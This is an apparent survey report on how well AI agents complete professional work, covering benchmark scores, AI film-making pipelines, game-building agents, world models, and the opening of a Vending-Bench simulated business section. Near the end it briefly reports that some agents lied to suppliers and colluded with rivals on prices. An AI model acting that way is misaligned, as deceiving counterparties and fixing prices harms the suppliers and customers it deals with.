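The testing firm Artificial Analysis runs its own version, GDPval-AA, and reports the results as Elo scores, a chess rating based on how often one competitor beats another. On the usual scale, an agent 100 points ahead of a rival wins about 64% of comparisons. In summer 2026 Claude Opus 5 led with 1861, more than 100 points above Fable 5, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse* (2026). In November Mowshowitz found that its successor, Opus 5.5, was still ahead of Fable 5.2.

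Elo scores show which agent's work a judge prefers, but even the preferred work may not be good enough to use. The RLI also has Elo scores, and Mazeika and colleagues made them easier to interpret by setting the human professionals' score at 1,000. The first agents scored between 411 and 509.

Agents' Last Exam has a more straightforward pass rate. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, built it with more than 300 professionals. Yiyou Sun, one of the researchers, said they wanted to test the prediction that agents would surpass people in almost all jobs in 2026 or 2027, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks* (2026). The same article reports that the best agents completed about a quarter of the tasks. The Executive Brief's *GPT-5.5 tops Agents' Last Exam with 24.0%* (2026) lists Fable 5 third on the June leaderboard, at 22.0%. Many models completed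 none of the hardest tasks.

GPT-6.2 Astra led this exam in November on partial credit, so comparing its score with the June pass rates can't show how many more tasks agents now finish.

### Why the scores differ so much

The easiest way to see what the tests measure is to follow the same models from one to another.

| Test | What the score counts | GPT-5.5 | Claude Fable 5 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
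| Remote Labor Index | Projects done at least as well as by the professional | 6.3% | 15.8% | Center for AI Safety |
| OSWorld 2.0, strict | Tasks with every checkpoint met | 13.0% | 36.1% | *OSWorld 2.0*; Anthropic |
| Agents' Last Exam | Tasks passed | 24.0% | 22.0% | The Executive Brief |
| OSWorld 2.0, partial | Average share of credit per task | 49.5% | 72.9% | *OSWorld 2.0*; Anthropic |

GPT-5.5's scores range from 6% to 50%. Its two OSWorld scores, 13% and 50%, come from the same tasks and differ only because the higher one includes credit for unfinished work. Epoch AI's 65% also includes partial credit, so it is best compared with the 50%. The gap between it and the RLI's 15.8% doesn't show that agents are four times better at research than at design.

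The type of work matters too. GPT-5.5 was slightly ahead of Fable 5 on Agents' Last Exam, yet completed fewer than half as many projects on the RLI, where Fable 5's 3D modelling was visibly better. Budgets and scaffolds also differed, so the table can't show exactly how much of the reversal was due to the type of work. Still, the results make it hard to believe that every test measures, more or less accurately, a single level of professional ability.

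Test designers disagree about which work to include. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) criticize GDPval and Agents' Last Exam for choosing fields by their share of the economy or from a standard list of occupations. They argue that AI's impact is very uneven, and that a test of the best models should cover the fields where they will matter most. Their benchmark, GDPx, has 206 tasks in areas such as chip design, cybersecurity, finance and biology.

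That seems a sensible way to track the most expensive models, since few clients would pay for one to do routine work. It is less useful for judging how far agents can go in creative work, because GDPx has no category for film, animation or graphic design. Even a perfect score would not show whether an agent could finish the Skyline advertisement.

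## Making a film

In July 2026 the best agent on the Remote Labor Index could not produce a sixty-second cartoon advertisement that a client would have accepted. Longer films are also difficult to keep consistent. An AI video model generates a clip a few seconds long from a description and keeps no memory of it, but a film consists of hundreds of such clips, and each has to match the faces, rooms and events in the earlier ones.

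By the end of 2026, agents could turn a short story into an animated film several minutes long without human help. The best-known AI feature films made for cinemas and festivals all had human directors, and most also involved a good deal of other human work.

### From a story to a finished film

Film agents are usually pipelines in which a planner turns the story into a list of shots, a generator makes each shot, and a critic checks the result and requests corrections. *Better Call CineCrew* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) splits these roles further, into a crew that includes a showrunner, a cinematographer and a reviewer of the raw footage. The crew members are AI models with different instructions. They coordinate through a shared file that lists every shot with its characters, props, camera movement and links to earlier shots.

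Tests of these pipelines mostly start from a story that a person wrote, so they show how well an agent adapts a story but give very little evidence of whether it could think of one worth filming. *FilmWorld* (Zuo, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) used texts of roughly 1,000 to 3,000 English words, or the Chinese equivalent. Its agent has to invent details that the prose leaves out. If a woman comes home at dusk, for example, the agent must choose the season, the weather and the colour of the light. The typical failure at this stage is leaving out an event. In one passage from *The Man in a Case*, a man falls downstairs, a woman he might have married laughs at him, and he takes to his bed. FilmWorld was the only system in the comparison that showed all six of the passage's events.

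Next, the agent turns the script into a storyboard, with a camera position for each shot and a place for each actor. A person can read this plan and change it before paying for any video. The weak point is passing the plan to the video model. *Video Generation Meets Agent Harness* (2026), a survey of these systems, notes that a video model may interpret "slow dolly-in" (moving the camera gently towards the subject) loosely, whereas 3D software follows a camera path exactly. In *VOL-Agent*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) use this precision by letting their agent build a rough scene in the 3D program Blender, render plain figures moving through it, and give the video model that footage to follow. This raised the average score given by an AI judge from 3.75 to 4.15 out of 5.

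To keep characters and places consistent, the agent generates reference pictures and reuses them in later shots. FilmWorld makes a separate picture for each combination of person, age and costume, so the ferry pilot has one in uniform and another in a hospital gown. When Zuo and colleagues removed these pictures, the automatic score for character consistency fell from 82 to 55 out of 100. The pictures prevent the best-known failure in AI film, a face that changes between shots. Boing Boing's *AI-generated Christian persecution movie is exactly as bad as you'd expect* (2025) complained of this in *Marked or Delivered*, an early AI feature. Somebody still has to choose the face, because reference pictures also preserve a dull design.

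The agent usually generates a shot by first making a still picture, called a keyframe, which a video model then animates. Google's Veo 3.1 produced eight-second clips for a student film described below, and FilmWorld's shots, made with Alibaba's Wan 2.7, last up to 15 seconds. Chen and colleagues list the usual faults: characters whose appearance changes, props that are duplicated or jump across the room, and room layouts that change. A clip can also end before the planned action is complete, for example with the ferry pilot still at the wheelhouse door when the plan has him entering.

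Pipelines handle that problem in opposite ways. FilmWorld sets how every shot begins and ends before generating any video, so it can generate many shots at once. Running six in parallel cut the time per keyframe from 0.61 minutes to 0.11. VOL-Agent waits for each clip to finish and bases the next request on what the clip actually shows. If a clip ends with the pilot at the door, the next shot can start there.

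For dialogue, CineCrew synthesizes the voice first and gives the recording to the video model along with the keyframe. It can also add sound effects and music. When the dialogue fails, the lips don't match the words or the delivery is stiff. A person with an ear for performance is still useful here, and some AI filmmakers prefer real actors' voices.

An agent can easily join the clips, add subtitles and mix the sound. This is closer to assembly than to editing, because the planner has largely fixed the order and length of the shots before any footage exists. A human editor watches the footage and may find that a scene works better without its first half minute. Bad editing hurts the pacing, so the film drags or feels restless.

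The last stage is revision after viewing. Savytski, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Creative Intent and Visual Quality*, tried it with and without a person in charge. Without one, 50 simulated viewers (language models imitating film critics and YouTube commenters) commented on one-minute videos over five rounds. The agent removed a floating bag and a stray phone light, and filled a half-empty station platform with commuters. But it often introduced new faults while fixing old ones, and most of the improvements were local.

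The revisions were more substantial when a person was in charge. High-school students with no film-making experience wrote a ten-minute film about an AI assistant that takes control of humanity. They decided when to regenerate a shot and which of the simulated critics' suggestions to follow. One critique was that the film often fell into "generic sci-fi tropes", and the students turned a bland laboratory scene into a tense break-in. The system composed several pieces of music for each clip, and the students picked one and timed it to the picture.

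### How good the results are

Human viewers have rated films from all four systems.

| System | Length of film tested | Judges | Result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CineCrew | At least 5 consecutive clips | 24 participants | 4.25 out of 5 | 3.67 for the next-best system |
| FilmWorld | 69–244 shots | 6 annotators | 4.25 out of 5 | 3.33 for the next-best system |
| Savytski and colleagues' system | 10 minutes | 20 people at a school screening | 4.1 out of 5 | 2.4 for an unrefined version |
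| VOL-Agent | On the scale of minutes | 5 evaluators with film backgrounds | Ranked first | Three other systems |

FilmWorld's result is the most relevant to autonomy. Its agent was given a story and did everything else, so the films count as unassisted adaptations. The films have up to 244 shots, so some are probably longer than the ferry film would be. The students' film is assisted work, because the students wrote the script and chose the music.

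Unlike the Remote Labor Index, none of these studies compared the results with a professional's work, so a score of 4.25 shows only that viewers liked a film better than other AI films. FilmWorld's films were also all in one anime style, which probably hides more faults than photorealism would. The student film's rise from 2.4 to 4.1 can't be credited to the students alone, since the refined version also benefited from the simulated critics.

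Yang and colleagues' results suggest that the video model matters at least as much as most pipelines. They ran all the agent systems on the same video model, MiniMax-H3, and also tested that model without an agent. Three of the seven rival pipelines scored lower than the model alone, which scored 3.28 out of 5. A stronger video model, ByteDance's Seedance 2.0-fast, scored 3.71 without an agent, higher than every rival pipeline and about level with VOL-Agent without Blender. Seedance scored 3.9 for keeping characters consistent and 4.0 for places, but only 3.3 for transitions between shots.

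When pipelines do help, most of the benefit seems to come from the written plan and less from the critic. Removing FilmWorld's record of characters and places cut its average score from 90.2 to 84.3, while removing its critic cut it only to 88.3. VOL-Agent's score fell slightly more without its structured plan than without its critic. In CineCrew, removing the structured shot list cut the score for how clearly each story moment comes across from 4.90 to 3.05, while removing the reviewer barely changed it. AI judges gave all these scores, so the scores are better evidence of consistency than of whether a film is good.

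### What ninety minutes of video would cost

Film-makers reject many takes, so an agent has to generate several times as much video as the film uses. A 90-minute film (5,400 seconds) with shots averaging four seconds has 1,350 shots. If one take in five is usable, the agent needs about 6,750 takes, or 27,000 seconds of video. Prices depend on the model, the resolution and whether sound is included. The video would cost $2,700 at an assumed ten cents a second, or $10,800 at forty cents.

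The rate of one usable take in five is also an assumption. FilmWorld's automatic check accepted 63% of first takes for easy stories and 52% for hard ones. If retries passed at the same rates, 1,350 shots would need only about 2,200 to 2,600 takes. But a director would probably reject many of the takes that passed the check.

The number of takes per shot varies widely around the average of five. If each take has an independent 20% chance of being usable, about a third of the shots (0.8⁵, or 33%) will still have no usable take after five attempts. Some shots, such as two sailors passing a rope, may fail every time until someone rewrites the scene. The agent may also have to pay for footage it doesn't use. If it keeps only half of each eight-second clip it buys, each second of footage in the film costs twice as much.

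Watching the takes can easily cost more than generating them. A person who spends one minute on each of 6,750 takes needs about 113 hours, which costs more than $5,600 at $50 an hour. Late changes add to both costs. If the director changes the heroine's coat in 300 shots, generating five new takes of each shot costs $600 at ten cents a second, and someone has to watch another 1,500 clips.

An agent could watch the clips instead, but it would have to judge them well. In an experiment by Yang and colleagues, having the system pick the best of six takes raised the average score only from 3.98 to 4.01, whereas a single revision based on the critic's comments raised it to 4.16. Knowing what went wrong was evidently more useful than simply trying again. The system may also have been unable to tell which take was best, in which case a human director might have got much more out of the same six clips.

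The $2,700 also excludes the script, design, voices, sound, editing and marketing. The Chinese feature *Sanxingdui: Future Past* cost $1.5 million, and even ten times $2,700 would have been less than 2% of that.

### Films that have reached an audience

*Dreams of Violets*, a drama about the killing of protesters in Iran in January 2026, is closest to the low end of that estimate. It cost less than $2,000, according to *“Dreams of Violets” to World Premiere at Tribeca Festival*, a press release from Fountain 0, the company behind the film. Ash Koosha made it at night over two months, his brother Pooya handled post-production, and AI generated every image. At ten cents a second, $2,000 buys 20,000 seconds of video, enough for three to four takes of every shot in a 90-minute film. The figure is believable for video generation alone, but it presumably leaves out wages for the brothers and the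 cost of the tools they had developed. The Tribeca Festival chose to show the film in June 2026, so two people can now make a feature that a major festival will accept. It is still assisted work, because people directed the film and did the post-production.

*Critterz*, a family animation backed by OpenAI, is a much larger production. The Next Web's *Sora shutdown leaves Critterz at the Cannes market without its model* puts the budget at under $30 million and the schedule at about nine months, compared with three years for a similar conventional film. The film has three human writers and a human director, and the brief called for a "human-led but AI-assisted" production. In March 2026, OpenAI announced that it was closing Sora, the video model the film-makers relied on for the film's sequences. *Critterz* missed its planned premiere at Cannes in May, although buyers saw some footage there.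 Its producers began looking for a new AI partner and now plan to release it in the first quarter of 2027, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Film ‘Critterz’ Looks for Tech Partner After OpenAI* (2026).

The producers of *Sanxingdui* had a milder version of the same problem. They restarted from scratch five times to keep up with new AI tools, according to Realtid's *AI-film släpptes på bio*, which draws on reporting by The Economist. A video model can become outdated before a feature film is finished, so an agent that works on one film for months would also have to choose between restarting and falling behind.

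*Sanxingdui* opened in Chinese cinemas in October 2026. BGR's *China's $1.5 Million AI-Generated Movie Is A Box Office Disaster* reports that nearly 100 people worked on it over two years, and that it had more than 10,000 showings on its first day. City News Service's *China's First Fully AI-Made Cinema Feature Draws Sparse Audiences* reports an average of about one viewer per showing. The film earned about $180,000 in four days and, according to Realtid, 1.9 million yuan in its first month, less than a fifth of its budget. Some viewers praised the pictures and the music, while others complained about inconsistent faces, poor lip-syncing, rapid cutting and a disjointed story. AI helped with the script, but the team also included professional screenwriters and cinematographers, so here too AI was assisting people.

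People did even more on *Gods Don't Give Gifts*, a science-fiction film by the YouTube creator Zack London that opened in a few US cinemas on 4 December. AI generated every image, but the script, direction, editing, music and voices are human, according to ČT24's *První celovečerní AI film v amerických kinech je sci-fi*. In CBS News' *First-ever fully AI movie hits theaters*, London says that about 31 people worked on it and describes a year of 60-hour weeks. If only ten of them worked those hours, they spent about 30,000 hours on the film. The film is assisted work in which AI replaced the camera, sets and actors' bodies.

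xAI's video generator, Grok Imagine, has so far produced a shorter film than Elon Musk promised. In July he said it would make a full-length *Odyssey* by the end of the year, and in October a seven-minute first episode came out. A studio and a human director worked on it, according to *Grok drops first seven minutes of AI-generated ‘Odyssey’* (2026), so the episode is assisted work as well. The article cites a TechCrunch review that found some shots convincing enough to pass for real actors at sea, but the dialogue stiff and the whole without momentum.

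AI has been far more successful in microdramas, short serials that people watch on their phones. *China's first AI-generated film to get a theatrical release flops* (Ganglani, 2026) reports that AI generated more than 95% of the roughly 120,000 microdramas released in China in the first quarter of 2026, up from almost none a year earlier. Some cost as little as $3,000. These figures count titles, not viewing time, and people may have written the plots or chosen the takes for titles counted as AI-generated. Most probably had some human help, though nobody can be spending long on a microdrama that costs $3,000. The format also suits video models because an episode can end before inconsistencies accumulate.

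An unassisted feature might still sell, since *Sanxingdui* received a Chinese release permit and *Dreams of Violets* sold tickets in New York. Awards are harder to get. The Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences ruled *Gods Don't Give Gifts* ineligible for the animation Oscar because its rules define animation as movement that people create. London's team plans to appeal, citing *Apollo 10½*, which artists drew over footage of live actors and which the Academy also disqualified at first. According to bzh.life's *«Gods Don’t Give Gifts»*, the rules have also excluded AI actors and AI-written scripts since May 2026, but treat other uses of AI as neutral. A film made with no human help could therefore be excellent and still be ineligible for several of the main awards.

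### Whether taste is the hard part

Many film-makers and critics think that better video models won't be enough. *Elon Musk Says That Grok AI Will Remake Christopher Nolan’s ‘The Odyssey’* (PetaPixel, 2026) quotes PetaPixel writer Jeremy Gray, who compares even good-looking AI films to cotton candy, sweet for a moment and then unsatisfying. The comparison rests on the argument that a director makes thousands of choices to say something in particular. A model that makes a plausible choice each time may produce a film whose shots are all fine but don't matter.

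Zuo and colleagues found some support for this when they compared an AI judge's scores with human ratings of the same 90 films. The correlation was 0.71 for faithfulness to the story and 0.55 for consistency, but only 0.33 for cinematic presentation, which covers how a film looks, sounds and flows. An agent can use a judge like this to notice that the pilot's beard has disappeared. The judge would be much less reliable at deciding which of two endings people will find more moving, so giving the agent more attempts may not help much.

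However, the low correlation may partly reflect the test. All six systems used the same image and video models and the same anime style, so the films differed less in presentation than in story, and the judge had less to detect. The complaints about *Sanxingdui* were also largely about faces, lips and cutting, craft problems that better models and pipelines could fix. And the simulated critic's objection to "generic sci-fi tropes" was about taste. The students agreed with it, although they had to work out what to do instead.

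Agents can also learn to imitate a style, which is the easier part of taste. VOL-Agent can study a reference film and write itself instructions for directing in the same manner. In 80% of comparisons, another AI judge found the results closer to the reference than those made by giving the film directly to the video model. But the results hardly improved when the agent revised its instructions. The new version won 24% of comparisons with the old one, lost 19% and tied the rest.

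Audiences may value things unrelated to the skill on screen. City News Service contrasts *Sanxingdui* with *Niu Lai*, a crude handmade animation that earned 64 million yuan on a budget of less than 100,000. A mother and son had spent five years making it, and their story drew people to the cinema. An agent working alone can't offer such a story, however good its films become. But *Niu Lai* is a rare case, as plenty of devoted film-makers never find an audience, and many microdrama viewers seem content without a story like this behind what they watch.

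*Gods Don't Give Gifts* will be a useful test when it reaches more cinemas in January 2027. It combines AI images with human writing, acting and editing, so a success would suggest that audiences don't object to the images themselves. But London already has 1.6 million YouTube subscribers, according to TheWrap's *AI Film 'Gods Don't Give Gifts' Hopes to Tap YouTube Following*, so a success could partly reflect that following.

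## Building a game or virtual world

A game has to respond sensibly every time a player does something unexpected, such as walking the wrong way, quitting halfway through a fight or trying to jump off a pier. This makes it harder to check before release than a film, where every viewer sees the same frames and the maker can check them all.

AI can make a game or virtual world in two ways. An agent can write the code and assemble the 3D models for a game engine, the software that draws the scene, detects collisions and handles the controls. Or a world model can generate the view frame by frame as the user moves, without an engine. World models produce a rich-looking place within seconds but can't keep it consistent for long. A world built in an engine persists and follows exact rules, but somebody has to make and test every part of it. In 2026, agents working alone rarely delivered a game that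 a player could finish.

### Worlds generated as the user moves

When a user asks a world model for a foggy harbour at dusk, it generates an opening view. If the user then presses the forward key, the model generates the next frame from the recent frames and that key press, and it repeats this 24 times a second. In heise online's *Like 2021 with LLMs*, researchers working on Genie, Google DeepMind's world model, explain that the model learns how a world changes in response to each action. A user who bumps into a ball on the floor makes it roll, according to Google's *Ask a Techspert*, although no programmer wrote a rule for balls.

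The weakness of world models is memory. If a player opens a gate in an ordinary game, the engine stores the gate's state until code changes it. A world model has to infer from its recent output whether the gate should be open. In late 2024 this inference could fail within a second. Willison (2024) described Oasis, an imitation of the game Minecraft, in which looking straight up at the sky made the model lose the player's location and generate a new world.

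Memory has improved since then. Genie 3 took up to a minute of earlier detail into account, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's Genie 3 creates interactive 3D worlds that stay consistent*. Its successor, Genie 4, came out in October 2026 and keeps a scene consistent for up to two minutes, according to *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and move* (Gangwar, 2026). But both models run at 720p and 24 frames per second, according to *Genie 3* (Parker-Holder and Fruchter, 2025) and Google's *Genie 4 is now available on the Gemini API*.

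Genie 4 lets the user do more, however. The user moves with the keyboard and can type instructions to change the weather, move the camera or add a character. The model also generates sound, including speech from characters who react to events. For complicated instructions, a second model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, breaks the goal into steps and checks the generated frames to keep them consistent with it. Google's announcement for developers doesn't mention a way for two people to enter the same world. Subscribers to Google's AI Ultra plan got access on 18 November (Rivas and Kumar, 2026, *Genie 4 is now available*).

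Smartmania's *Genie 4* lists several limits that DeepMind acknowledges. A session lasts only a few minutes. Objects may change during long sessions, after several complex edits, or when the user moves around. Text in the world is often legible only if the user included the words in the prompt. *Google's Genie 4 creates worlds you can walk through* (Popular AI, 2026) gives the example of a player who turns a corner in a castle and comes back to find an extra tower. That would be a problem for a game designer, though it might not bother a film-maker trying out camera angles.

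Genie 4 is therefore better for trying out an idea than for running a game. A designer can walk through the foggy harbour before anyone writes code for it and notice, for example, that the fog hides the landing stage.

World Labs' Marble avoids much of the memory problem by making the whole place in advance. The user supplies text, an image, a video or a rough 3D layout, and Marble produces a 3D world that, according to *Generated, Editable Virtual Spaces*, the user can export and modify. World Labs' *Release notes* (2026) date versions 1.1 and 1.1 Plus to April. Version 1.1 has better lighting and fewer visual faults, and 1.1 Plus makes larger spaces, according to Messina's *World Labs Launches Marble 1.1 Update with Enhanced 3D World Generation Capabilities*. The extra tower should not appear in a Marble castle, because the castle already exists when the player arrives. But Marble makes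 only the scenery, so someone still has to program a harbour's boats, passengers and fares.

Companies evidently see a market for both kinds of model. The Indian Express' *What is Genie 4, Google's new world model* reports that the chip company AMD bought World Labs for $8.2 billion and the video company Runway has released its own interactive world model.

### How an agent builds a game

To build a game in a game engine, an agent first turns a design document into a plan of the scenes, objects, controls and rules. It finds or generates a 3D model for each object and gives it a collision shape, an invisible outline that the engine uses to detect contact. It then writes scripts for the rules, such as how many passengers fit on a ferry. The engine imports the files and compiles the code, which exposes some mistakes immediately. Finally, the agent launches the game, sends key presses, looks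 at screenshots and fixes what went wrong.

Research on agents that build games is very recent. *GameDevBench* (2026), the first benchmark of agents working in a game engine, appeared in February and remarks that the task had seemed inconceivable until recently. By June, *GameCraft-Bench* (2026) required a complete project that launches and gave no credit for parts that a person would have to assemble. In September, *SWE-Game* (2026) gave agents 247 tasks based on 41 existing games. The best score for building a game from a short brief was about 50 out of 100. Scores stayed below 60 even when agents had a full design document or a partly built game to complete.

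*From Code to Playable Systems* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on building whole games in Unity, Unreal Engine, Godot, Defold and Roblox Studio. For each of 50 games, the agent received a design document, a bare project with artwork, and one hour. A hidden program then played the finished game with ordinary controls. It checked rules such as "a dash spends one charge", tried to reach the ending, and closed and reopened the game to see whether the player's progress had been saved. Seven combinations of model and scaffold attempted each game three times, making 1,050 runs.

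The agents almost always produced something that compiled and opened, earning about nine of the ten points for this on every engine. But the test program reached the ending in only 16% of runs, and only 4% of runs produced a game that met all the critical requirements. GPT-6 Astra averaged 65 out of 90, while no other combination exceeded 41. Engineers directing coding agents averaged 87.3, so such agents can produce nearly complete games when a person supervises them.

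The engineers also had more time, 6 to 14 hours per game. Dong and colleagues doubt that this explains the gap, because about nine in ten agent runs finished before their one-hour limit. The limit may still have mattered, because the instructions opened with a warning about it, which could have led agents to plan smaller games.

Longer builds have not solved the problem. In *3D GameDev Arena*, Bai, Jian and colleagues (2026) had agents build 108 games in 14 genres, each modelled on one part of a commercial title, such as a single boss fight or a two-lap race. The agents started from an empty folder and had to find or generate their own 3D models. The median build took 2.6 to 7.9 hours, depending on the AI model, and the longest build used 2.13 billion tokens.

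Bai and colleagues scored the games in three ways. Programs tested the rules, AI judges rated recordings of play, and people played two games built from the same description and chose the better one without knowing which model had made each. All scores in the table are out of 100. Human preference is the estimated chance of beating an average rival.

| Model | Rules | 3D presentation | Playability | Human preference |
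|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 64.7 | 57.8 | 68.4 | 69.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 59.4 | 58.5 | 69.5 | 69.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 59.8 | 42.3 | 64.9 | 25.9 |
| GLM-5.3 | 51.2 | 23.5 | 54.9 | 35.8 |

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi K3 did equally well on tests of the rules, but people strongly preferred Astra's games.

Bai and colleagues had an AI reviewer sample steps from the logs of three of the models, and at least 96% of the steps it could judge still served the game the agent had set out to build. So an agent can stay on task for several hours and still make a game that few people prefer.

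### What GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable have shown

OpenAI demonstrated game development at GPT-6 Astra's launch and says the model can create, host and share a game directly from a prompt. Latent Space, whose writers had early access, expected many of the launch demonstrations to feature the 3D program Blender. The demonstrations show that the model can sometimes do such work, but not how often, because a company chooses which attempts to publish, and OpenAI notes that the clips are edited excerpts.

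Astra's measured results are 65 out of 90 for whole games, the scores in the table above, and 95.9% on BenchCAD, a test of computer-aided design. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 84.3% on a version of BenchCAD that Anthropic had modified. Neither Dong and colleagues nor Bai and colleagues tested a Fable model. The closest measured evidence for Fable is its 3D work on the Remote Labor Index, including the engagement ring with crude prongs, so how well Fable 5.2 builds games is still unknown.

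A high score in computer-aided design doesn't carry over to games as well as one might expect. A ring only needs the right shape, while a game character also has to bend at the knees, stand on the floor and react when hit. Bai and colleagues gave all four AI models access to a 3D generator, but only Astra got generated 3D models working in playable games, and only in a small share of them. Most of the games used simple built-in shapes. Kimi K3 downloaded an average of 13 models per game, each with its own scale and orientation, and its games still looked worse than Astra's.

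### What goes wrong on the screen

Dong and colleagues describe three games that failed in different ways. One was a platform game that scored 15 out of 100. Its counters for health and keys were correct, but the agent had put the hero, enemies and springs underneath the room, so the player sees an empty level and cannot reach the goal.

In a ball-rolling game that scored 57, the holes on the screen didn't match the positions of the traps, so a player could set off a trap by rolling onto floor that looked safe. The camera also cut off the starting ball and the exit. The third game, which scored 96, had working rules, and the main problem a player would notice was that buttons covered the signs.

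Games built by stronger agents tend to fail later in play. The weakest agents left much of the game unbuilt. Mid-level agents built it, but the rules broke during play. The strongest lost the largest share of points on restarting, moving between levels and reopening a saved game, and someone testing only the first five minutes would miss these failures.

Controls are a common weakness too. In 86% of the games in Bai and colleagues' study, AI judges rated the menus, prompts and transitions higher than the game's response to the player's actions. In about half of GLM-5.3's games, a player often couldn't tell whether a key press had worked. Menus resemble the websites that agents already build well, while an attack has to combine the key press, animation, camera and enemy's reaction within a fraction of a second.

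### Why playtesting is the bottleneck

An action game, unlike a web page, keeps changing while an agent studies a screenshot. If the agent takes three seconds to choose its next move, a game running at 60 frames per second advances 180 frames. The Center for AI Safety names playtesting a real-time game as work that a skilled professional can do quickly but agents still can't do.

Agents can play games in which they have time to think between moves. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle environments of this kind. So agents probably find it harder to act quickly and notice how a game feels than to work out its rules.

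An agent can get around the speed problem by writing a script that presses the keys, or by slowing the game down. This works well for checking a game's rules. On *SWE-Game*, programs that operated the games achieved 93% balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on working and on broken behaviours) in judging whether a behaviour worked, compared with 78% for an AI judge watching video. But a script can confirm that a jump reaches the ledge without showing whether it feels heavy, and slowing the game changes how the jump feels.

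AI judges are a poor substitute for human players in evaluating games. Bai and colleagues' AI judges rated Kimi K3's games ten points higher for playability than GLM-5.3's, but people preferred GLM-5.3's. The judges saw only short, silent recordings of planned moments, and in 63% of those moments the testing software had helped set up the scene. A person who plays a whole session also notices whether the game stays fun.

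Agents could test their games much more than they do. In Dong and colleagues' study, playing the game and looking at it took up at most 13% of any agent's steps, and Kimi K3 did neither. Kimi K3 scored 6 out of 90 on Defold, where many errors appear only when the game runs, and 56 on Unity, which catches more errors before the game starts. The same games also usually scored higher when agents rebuilt them on Unity and Unreal Engine than they did on the lighter engines.

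Bai and colleagues conclude that testing the running game leads to games players prefer, but their figures only partly support this. Complete builds with tests made up about 80% of the debugging by the two popular OpenAI models, while the less popular Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 relied mainly on checks that run without rendering a frame. However, live browser checks made up a larger share of debugging by the two less popular models (17% and 21%) than by the OpenAI models (8% and 11%). The models also differ in many other ways, so differences in testing may not explain why people preferred some games.

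Dong and colleagues have better evidence, because they kept the model the same and changed its instructions. They told agents to list the points a player must reach, play through them, and replay the affected parts after every repair. On 15 difficult games, this raised the average scores of three models by 14 to 24 points out of 90 within the same hour. They didn't test these instructions with Astra, and the score measures whether a game works but not whether anyone enjoys it.

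Enjoyment depends partly on balance and difficulty, which vary with the player. An agent that wrote the game knows where any hidden obstacles are, so it can't judge whether a newcomer has a fair chance of avoiding them. Human testers have a milder form of the same problem, since each can play a game for the first time only once.

### A harbour for eight players

Suppose the director of the ferry film wants a small online world to go with it. Up to eight players share a harbour and crew two ferries, one fast and one large, which compete for passengers in ten-minute matches. Each ferry keeps its upgrades between visits, and the players can chat.

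An agent would have to build this in a game engine, because the ferries need exact positions and fares that every player agrees on. The director could still use Genie 4 to try out the fog and Marble to make the scenery. The table gives a reasonable estimate of what the best agents could finish and check on their own at the end of 2026. Its estimates for shared play are less certain, because Dong and colleagues tested only single-player games.

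| Part | Can an agent finish it? | Can an agent check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Fares, seats and scoring | Usually, after repairs | Yes, with test cases |
| Menus and instructions | Yes | Mostly, from screenshots |
| Harbour and boats in 3D | Yes, if simple shapes will do | Size and position, but not appeal |
| Steering and camera | A first version | Response time, but not feel |
| Eight players in one harbour | A first version | The rules, but not how delays feel |
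| Saved upgrades | Often, after repairs | Yes, by closing and reopening the world |
| Balance between the ferries | A first set of numbers | Only with programs as players |
| Chat and moderation | A filter and a report button | Only against abuse it thinks to test |

Sharing the harbour creates problems that a single-player game doesn't have. Suppose one seat is left on the fast ferry and two players press the boarding key at almost the same time. Each player's computer shows the seat as free. A central server has to accept one request, reject the other, and send everyone the new passenger list.

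An agent can check this thoroughly by writing a program that plays as a visitor, running eight copies with a delay added to each connection, and having them all rush for the last seat. If exactly one copy gets aboard every time, the rule very probably works. But a rejected player may have seen herself step aboard before the game returned her to the pier. The agent can measure how often this happens and how many milliseconds it lasts, but only players can say whether it is bearable.

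Balance is harder to test. The agent can have its programs play 1,000 matches overnight. If the fast ferry beats the large one in 620 of them, its win rate is 62%, give or take about three percentage points, so the agent should probably slow the fast ferry down. But that figure applies only to matches between these programs. If human players discover that the large ferry can block the harbour entrance, the fast one may hardly ever win.

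Testing balance with people to the same precision would take 1,000 ten-minute matches with eight players each, or about 1,330 hours of player time. A hundred matches would take about 133 hours, but the margin of error would be nearly ten percentage points either way. If the agent then changes the ferry's speed, much of that testing has to be repeated.

The director would learn more per hour by inviting eight friends for an evening. Within a few matches, they could show her that the steering feels sluggish, that nobody reads the instructions, or that the winning crew spends most of its time blocking the harbour entrance. The agent could fix each of these problems once someone told it about them.

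## Running a business in simulation

A shopkeeper may wait months to find out whether she chose the right supplier, and she can't replay the year with a different one. In a simulated business, software plays the customers and suppliers, and every agent starts with the same money in the same market. Researchers can run the same year many times, cheaply, and nobody gets hurt when the company fails. In the best-known simulation, a year costs $104 in model fees with OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and $810 with GPT-6 Astra, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026).

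By the end of 2026, the best agents could run a simple simulated business for a year without human help and make a profit. They earned far less than a skilled person probably would have, and they did worse in simulations where the effects of a bad decision appear weeks later. Some of them also lied to suppliers and agreed with rivals to keep prices high.

### A year with a vending machine

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* gives an agent $500 and a vending machine in San Francisco with a $2 daily fee. The agent has one simulated year to make as much money as it can, but the run ends early if it fails to pay the fee for more than ten days in a row. Its score is its bank balance on the last day. Unsold stock doesn't count, so it makes sense to let supplies run down in December.

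The agent searches the internet for wholesalers and emails them to ask for prices. Its inbox updates overnight, so each round of bargaining takes at least a day. The goods arrive at a storeroom, and the agent moves them to the machine, sets prices and collects the cash. Sales vary with the price, the day of the week, the season and the weather. Some suppliers quote absurd prices or change the terms after a deal. Others are honest but go out of business. Deliveries arrive late, and customers write in to demand refunds.

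Each of these steps is the kind of web task agents already do well, but doing them for a whole year is difficult. A run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, and the model generates 60 to 100 million tokens. That is far more than fits in a context window, so the agent has tools for keeping notes and setting reminders.

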